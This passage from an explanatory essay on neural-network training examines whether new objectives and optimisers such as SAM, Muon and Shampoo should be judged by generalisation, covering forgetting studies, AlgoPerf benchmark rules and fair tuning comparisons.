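$$L(w)+\frac{r^2}{2}\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. With $r=0.05$, a minimum with curvature 100 costs an extra 0.125 and one with curvature 2 costs 0.0025. SAM therefore prefers flat minima to sharp ones.

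The method has worked best for image classifiers that train for many passes. Xiangning Chen, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Boqing Gong reported in 2021 that it raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer by 5.3 points. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, which is hard to justify in single-pass training, where there is little overfitting to prevent.

Flatness does not fully explain these gains. In the model that predicts $ab\,x$, the curvature at a minimum is $a^2+b^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ give a curvature of 2 and $(10,0.1)$ about 100, although both make the same predictions on every input. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out that deep networks with the common ReLU activation can be rescaled in the same way. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues compared many modern networks and found that sharpness predicted performance on new data poorly. SAM's benefit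 also depends on computing the uphill move from a few examples, and nearly disappears when the move is computed from the whole training set. The written objective therefore does not fully describe what SAM does.

A benchmark that requires every entry to minimise the same objective would have to exclude SAM, or at least treat it as an optimiser combined with a regulariser. Nexus, which changes the objective by taking small steps on successive batches, raises the same problem. Nobody would exclude SGD with a large learning rate, although it raises a milder form of the problem.

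### Control runs

Judging a new objective takes at least four runs, with the old and new objectives each trained under standard and strong regularisation. Two runs would not have been enough on CelebA, where the worst-group loss brought no gain under standard regularisation and a gain of 49 points under a strong penalty. That gain came from combining the loss with the penalty, so neither figure measures the contribution of the objective alone.

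Each objective also needs its own tuning. Sagawa and colleagues searched the same range of penalties and stopping times for three objectives. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with the average loss, 83.3% when rare groups were sampled more often and 88.9% with the worst-group loss. Better regularisation alone therefore could not replace a new objective. On the sentence task the figures were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%, so sampling rare groups more often did not help there, even with tuned regularisation.

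Tuning can also make an apparent advantage vanish. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens in any order, and earlier studies had found that they beat ordinary next-token models on repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million unique tokens and then gave both kinds of model strong weight decay:

| Parameters (validation loss) | Next-token, decay 0.1 | Diffusion, decay 0.1 | Next-token, strong decay | Diffusion, strong decay |
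|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

The diffusion objective seemed clearly better with weak decay, but its lead disappeared with strong decay, which suggests that it had mostly been compensating for missing regularisation. The last two columns do not show that next-token prediction is better, because the reported loss of a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, and the diffusion models used a decay strength tuned for the next-token models. The strongly regularised next-token models also had a tuned learning rate, so decay was not the only change.

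A plot of test loss against training loss, like the one Erhan and colleagues made for pre-training, would help to explain a gain, with the training loss computed without loss weights, masks or penalties. If the new objective gives a lower test loss at the same training loss, it has done more than help the network fit the training data.

Another test is a single-pass run on fresh data, with the same number of steps and the same computation per step. An objective that works purely by preventing overfitting should stop helping in this setting and may do harm, as dropout does. If the gain persists, much of it probably comes from easier optimisation or a richer training signal.

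## Whether a new optimiser should have to improve generalisation

Inventors of optimisers mostly claim that their methods train networks faster. Whether they should also have to show better results on new data depends largely on whether weight decay and dropout work as well with the new optimiser as with the old one.

### The argument for separation

The argument for judging an optimiser by its speed alone has three premises:

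1. An optimiser's task is to lower the training objective.
2. Overfitting has its own remedies, such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping.
3. These remedies work alike under any optimiser.

So the inventor of a new optimiser owes no evidence about generalisation.

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that nobody trains a network just to lower its training loss. For this reason, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) score optimisers on held-out data in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*. A defender can reply that failures are easier to trace when optimisation and generalisation are judged separately. Kaiming He and colleagues, for example, could identify the problem with their 34-layer network because they looked at the training error separately. The objection hardly matters in single-pass training, where lowering the expected loss on fresh examples is the same as lowering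 the test loss. Premise 1 is a sensible convention, provided that something else prevents overfitting.

Premise 2 has good support when data are reused. A remedy can depend on the optimiser and still be useful, as long as an engineer can adjust it until it works. This answers the objection that the remedies act partly through the optimiser, with decay changing the effective learning rate and dropout's noise having a stronger effect when steps are larger. Whether the argument succeeds then depends on premise 3.

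### Do the remedies work alike?

Premise 3 is false if it means that the same setting suits every optimiser. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers separately on language models. The best decay coefficient was about 0.6 for Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount per step, and about 0.1 for AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues had found a much smaller best coefficient for Muon than for AdamW. Different learning rates explain part of these differences. An L2 penalty also acts differently under Adam than under SGD.

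Using a default weight decay can also bias a comparison of optimisers. AdamW's usual coefficient of 0.1 was well below the best values that Han and colleagues found at 20 tokens per parameter. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared coefficients of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 at a fixed learning rate. A coefficient of 0.5 worked best in short runs and 0.1 in long ones, so a shared default can favour different optimisers at different training lengths.

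It is more plausible that every optimiser has *some* setting at which the remedies work about as well, which is a weaker version of premise 3. The pattern of strong decay for short runs also appeared with a version of Muon. On repeated text, strong decay reduced overfitting under both AdamW and Muon.

The hardest case for the weaker version comes from a different problem. A network that trains on one task after another tends to lose its earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026), in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, trained a language model on four text-classification tasks in sequence. They froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, a technique known as LoRA. Two existing methods, O-LoRA and ELLA, add a penalty when a new update overlaps with what the model learned before. The table gives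 the average accuracy on all four tasks at the end:

| Penalty | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 81.2% |
| O-LoRA | 81.0% | 80.3% |
| ELLA | 79.6% | 71.2% |

Each penalty helped with AdamW, and Muon helped without a penalty. Combining Muon with a penalty brought no further gain, and ELLA with Muon did worst of all. That model learned each task less well, with an average accuracy of 72.7% straight after training on a task, compared with 81–83% for the other five combinations, but it did not forget more than they did.

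Under AdamW, the penalties made the updates smaller. Muon discards the size of the momentum matrix, so a penalty in the loss can change the direction of an update but hardly its size.

This refutes the strong version of premise 3 for these penalties but doesn't settle the weaker one. Sincari and colleagues kept the published settings in this test, so a milder penalty might have suited Muon. On a second benchmark, with eight very different tasks and step sizes roughly matched between optimisers, Muon improved all three methods by 3 to 8 points.

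The argument for separating optimisation from generalisation therefore holds only if the usual remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, still work with the new optimiser. Its designer should check this before relying on them.

### The argument for judging optimisers by their solutions

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A network's training objective has many near-minimal solutions.
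2. The optimiser selects among them.
3. They differ in ways that matter.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design optimisers for the solutions they reach, as well as for speed. They think research on how optimisers shape solutions has focused too much on performance on new examples from the same source as the training data, and should also cover properties such as sparsity and resistance to forgetting. They do not require every new optimiser to achieve a lower test loss.

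The first two premises are hard to dispute for networks that can fit their training data. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) studies financial time series, where there is little signal to learn, and finds that the optimiser can change the learned function even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable. A sceptic can object that large networks seem to reach about equally good solutions however they are trained, but on this evidence networks with equal loss can still behave differently.

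For premise 3, Pascanu and colleagues offer two small experiments on forgetting. They used Shampoo, an optimiser that multiplies the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each entry separately as Adam does. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac12 d^\top Hd$, where $d$ is the error in two weights and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the first weight is wrong, by 1, then $d=(1,0)$ and the gradient is $Hd=(1,0.9)$. Gradient descent moves the second weight almost as much as the first, although it was already right, and must later move it back. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives $(1,0)$, which changes only the wrong weight. Pascanu and colleagues argue that this unnecessary movement uses up capacity and disturbs what the network learned earlier. Shampoo only approximates this kind of correction.

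In one experiment, researchers trained a network with a single hidden layer on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with its pixels scrambled in a different order. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and gave them identical starting weights in each of ten repetitions. To keep overfitting out of the comparison, they stopped training on each task according to its test error. After the third task, Shampoo had the best average result across all three. Its hidden layer also used fewer independent directions.

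In the other experiment, a small network was trained for one pass on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap.

These results show that an optimiser *can* affect forgetting, but not how much this effect matters in practice. The networks were tiny, and the second comparison used Adam, not AdamW. Stopping on the test error also made the absolute results too favourable for every optimiser. Neither experiment included a method designed to prevent forgetting, so we cannot tell whether an explicit penalty would have done as well. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a method.

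### Larger tests of forgetting

Tests on language models confirm that the choice of optimiser affects forgetting, but they give no simple rule for which one causes less. Muon, which also works on whole matrices, reduced forgetting in the LoRA experiments, but *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports the opposite for models pretrained with AdamW. At the same loss on the new data, fine-tuning with Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one model and 2.1 times as much in another. Part of that difference probably comes from switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning.

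The proposed mechanism is also uncertain, because Pascanu and colleagues attribute Shampoo's advantage to representations that use fewer directions, while Ruan and colleagues attribute Muon's better transfer to representations that use more.

The strongest evidence for premise 3 comes from Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pretrained language models with 30 to 600 million parameters in nearly 600 runs, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, instructions and music in about 29,000 more. For each pretrained model, they plotted the loss on the new task against the loss on pretraining text to find the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

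Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss. With little pretraining data, it also gave the better compromise after fine-tuning, but with more data AdamW did. On one mathematics data set, the switch came at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest. The same switch occurred when Li and colleagues chose the pretraining settings for the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss.

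AdamW fitted worse, so better fitting can't explain its advantage here. The result also limits the more favourable findings of Ruan and colleagues, who reported lower loss on the new task after pretraining with Muon. The amount of pretraining data and the inclusion of forgetting may account for the difference.

Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on a ratio, which is the score of the right token minus the average score of the wrong ones, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the right token scores 6 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 3. When the ratio is higher, small disturbances less often give a wrong token the highest score. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets, and those trained with AdamW had it at large ones. In a simplified model of memory, the team proved that gradient descent gains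 on Muon in the same way after one training step. The proof doesn't cover AdamW, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Why not put the preference in the objective?

Even if solutions differ in important ways, the optimiser may not be the right place to choose between them. A preference built into the update rule is harder to isolate than a penalty in the objective, which an engineer can read, adjust in strength, and remove to see what it did.

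Pascanu and colleagues' answer is sparsity, meaning that most weights are close to zero and can be deleted. An existing method, Powerpropagation, replaces each weight $\theta$ with a power of another number, which makes small weights change slowly. They propose multiplying each gradient by $|\theta|^\beta$ to get the same effect. With $\beta=1$, a weight of 0.01 changes 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. They argue that no ordinary penalty added to the loss can replicate this effect exactly.

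That may be true of the path, but a penalty can sometimes lead to nearly the same end point. In the earlier model with one training example, every pair with $w_1+2w_2=5$ has zero loss. If both weights start at 0.01, small steps with $\beta=1$ multiply $w_1$ by some factor $u$ and $w_2$ by $u^2$. Solving $0.01u+0.02u^2=5$ gives $u\approx15.6$, so training ends at about $(0.16, 2.42)$, whereas gradient descent would end near $(1, 2)$. Smaller starting weights bring the result closer to $(0, 2.5)$. A very small penalty on the sum of the absolute weights also gives $(0, 2.5)$, from any starting point.

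Stating the preference explicitly also has limits. It is hard to write a penalty for forgetting without knowing the later tasks, and the LoRA experiments show that the same penalty can have different effects under different optimisers. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model often cannot change its architecture, but can still choose the optimiser. Pascanu and colleagues concede that it may be wrong to engineer preferences by hand at all, but reply that every optimiser already has some, so researchers might as well understand them.

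There are therefore strong reasons to study which solutions optimisers tend to reach, but only weak ones for requiring every new optimiser to reach solutions that generalise better, particularly where a penalty can achieve the same effect more explicitly.

### A middle position

Between the two lies a more limited requirement. A new optimiser need not improve generalisation, but it must not worsen it once regularisation has been retuned. If $T(o,r)$ is the test loss after training with optimiser $o$ and regularisation $r$ on a fixed budget, the requirement is

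$$\min_r T(\text{new},r)\;\le\;\min_r T(\text{old},r)+m ,$$

where $m$ is a small margin for random variation between runs. The regularisation $r$ includes the decay coefficient, the dropout rate and the stopping time, and each run also needs a suitable learning rate.

Testing the new optimiser catches any cases where the remedies fail to prevent overfitting. A supporter of separation might call the test redundant, but if the remedies work, the optimiser will pass easily. Test loss on data from the same source doesn't measure forgetting, which is a good reason to measure the loss that users care about. For a base model that developers will fine-tune, this means measuring loss after fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues did.

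A more practical objection is that retuning takes computation, which makes an optimiser worse if it needs a long search. The comparison should therefore include the computation used for tuning.

### A worked example

In an invented example, two optimisers train the same network for the same number of passes over a small data set. The default weight decay coefficient is 0.1, and retuning raises it to 0.2 for the old optimiser and 0.8 for the new one.

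| Optimiser (invented figures) | Training loss, default decay | Test loss, default decay | Training loss, retuned decay | Test loss, retuned decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| New | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

With the default weight decay, the new optimiser fits the training data far better than the old one but does worse on new data by 0.12. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that it generalises badly. Once the decay is retuned, the new optimiser does better on new data by 0.03. The default was nearly right for the old optimiser but far too weak for the new one, which is faster.

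Retuning only the new optimiser would also be misleading, because its lead would then appear to be 0.05. The new optimiser passes the test, but its generalisation gap after retuning is 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the old one. It does better overall because it fits the training data more closely.

Dahl and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the default columns. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tuned only the learning rate. AdamW reached a lower training loss than SGD with Nesterov momentum but a higher test error, 4.07% against 3.76%, which they attribute largely to overfitting. Because they did not tune regularisation, this does not show that AdamW is the worse choice. A small change to one block of the network also reversed the ranking, with an error of 7.26% for SGD and 4.20% for AdamW. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training brought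 SGD's error back down to 3.78%.

Comparing methods at a shared setting can also make the new method look better than it is. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, retested Apte's rule for Muon, which lowers weight decay along with the learning rate. At one shared setting, the rule beat constant decay by 0.035 bits per byte. The shared decay was too strong for both methods, but more so for constant decay. When Xin tuned the learning rate and decay separately for each method, the lead shrank to 0.0026, so poor tuning had accounted for more than 90% of it.

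The rest was small but consistent across four random seeds. In a simpler search over decay alone, it grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 as the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. These models are tiny, and the larger ones were run with only one seed per setting. Still, the result confirms that, at least at this scale, a smaller constant coefficient could have recovered much of Apte's gain.

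### How AlgoPerf draws the line

The rules of AlgoPerf, a public benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, are close to the middle position. Competitors submit a training algorithm, and the organisers measure how long it takes on fixed hardware to reach a target performance level on held-out data. The tasks include image classification, speech recognition and translation. An entry that doesn't reach the target within the time limit gets no credit for that task.

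Dahl and colleagues set the original targets with four standard optimisers. They gave each 200 trials per task, reran the best combination of optimiser and settings 20 times and took the median result. A competitor therefore has to match the performance of a well-tuned standard method on new data, and can then win only by being faster.

The rules let competitors control regularisation, because, as Dahl and colleagues put it, "some training algorithms may implicitly have a regularizing effect". The guiding principle is that anything applicable to every task belongs to the training algorithm:

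| Competitors may | Competitors may not |
|---|---|
| Choose the strength of weight decay or add an L2 penalty | Add regularisation that requires changing the model |
| Change the dropout rate where the model already has dropout | Add dropout layers |
| Select or reorder the training examples | Add new kinds of data augmentation |
| Control when batch normalisation updates its averages | Add or move normalisation layers |

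Under these rules, nobody has to decide whether an improvement came from the optimiser or the regulariser. That suits an engineer who wants a complete recipe, but a winning entry is not evidence about the optimiser alone. The benchmark also has early stopping built in, because timing ends when an entry first reaches the target, so it does not penalise later overfitting. If the new optimiser in the invented example, with default decay, had a test loss that fell to 0.61 before rising to 0.74, it would still meet a target of 0.62.

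Dahl and colleagues also warn against comparing runs tuned for different goals. They trained an image classifier with AdamW for 233,333 steps and again for 186,666, changing only the schedule's length. The median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference well within the random variation between runs. Anyone who compared the shorter run with a published result that used the longer schedule could claim to need 20% fewer steps without having improved the optimiser. The published run might be longer only because its team wanted the lowest possible error and had no reason to look for the shortest run that achieved it.

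### The 2025 and 2026 results

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports two winners from the first competition, which attracted 18 entries. A version of Shampoo won the category in which competitors could try five settings per task. It was about 28% faster on average than a baseline using NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the learning-rate schedule with an average of past weights, won the category that allowed no outside tuning and was about 8% faster than its baseline. In these averages, a missed target counts as one reached just after the time limit.

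Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that a training algorithm's specification should include its regularisation choices. They also acknowledge that a validation target does not test the effect of a change in the source of the data, so Shampoo's win is not evidence about the forgetting that interests Pascanu and colleagues.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) added a language model and newer optimisers. Each of the 13 entries had to use a single configuration for all nine tasks, apart from the batch size. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The better of two Muon entries came sixth and reached only four of the nine targets, though it was the fastest entry on two of them. It rose to fourth place when the organisers loosened the targets by 10%, and to first when they loosened them by 12%.

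Muon thus gets close to a good result quickly but often falls short of the target. The published scores do not include training losses, so they can't separate overfitting from incomplete fitting. The settings played a part. The other Muon entry, with different settings and software, reached the targets for a vision transformer and for medical image reconstruction, both of which the better-placed entry missed. Easing every target by the same percentage also helps more on some tasks than on others. With the eased targets, one baseline needed only 5% of its original time on advertising data, but 75% on web text.

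A separate search over 100 configurations per optimiser shows how much tuning matters. The score is the time budget divided by the time to reach the target, averaged over the tasks:

| Optimiser | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |

Muon is clearly ahead if an engineer can tune it for each task, and slightly behind otherwise. However, the search covered regularisation unevenly, varying label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels) for NAdamW but fixing both label smoothing and dropout at 0.1 for Muon. Some of the times are also extrapolated from unfinished runs.

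### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of a new optimiser needs to give each optimiser the same tuning budget. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, S, Mai and colleagues (2020) define an optimiser as an update rule and a probability distribution over its settings. They draw a fixed number of settings from that distribution, keep the best result, and average over many repetitions. If one setting in ten works well, five draws have a 41% chance of including a good one, and twenty draws have an 88% chance. On their nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable choice, even with large budgets.

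The range of settings searched matters as much as the number of trials. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW with 20 trials from a narrow range of settings and with 20 from a much wider range that included the narrow one. The median error on ImageNet was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the wide one. Researchers should therefore publish the ranges they searched, and search the learning rate and weight decay together.

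Researchers also need to compare finished runs, because an early lead may not last. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate falls. Results at one model size may also not carry over to another. A well-tuned AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as the fastest alternatives with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as much with 1.2 billion. In one widely used recipe, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many that inventors had claimed for new optimisers.

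A comparison of overfitting has to include many passes over the data. Each optimiser needs runs with default and retuned regularisation, several random seeds, and a record of training and test loss after every pass. The lowest test losses show whether the new optimiser meets the middle requirement, and test losses at matched training loss show whether it does more than fit the training data better.
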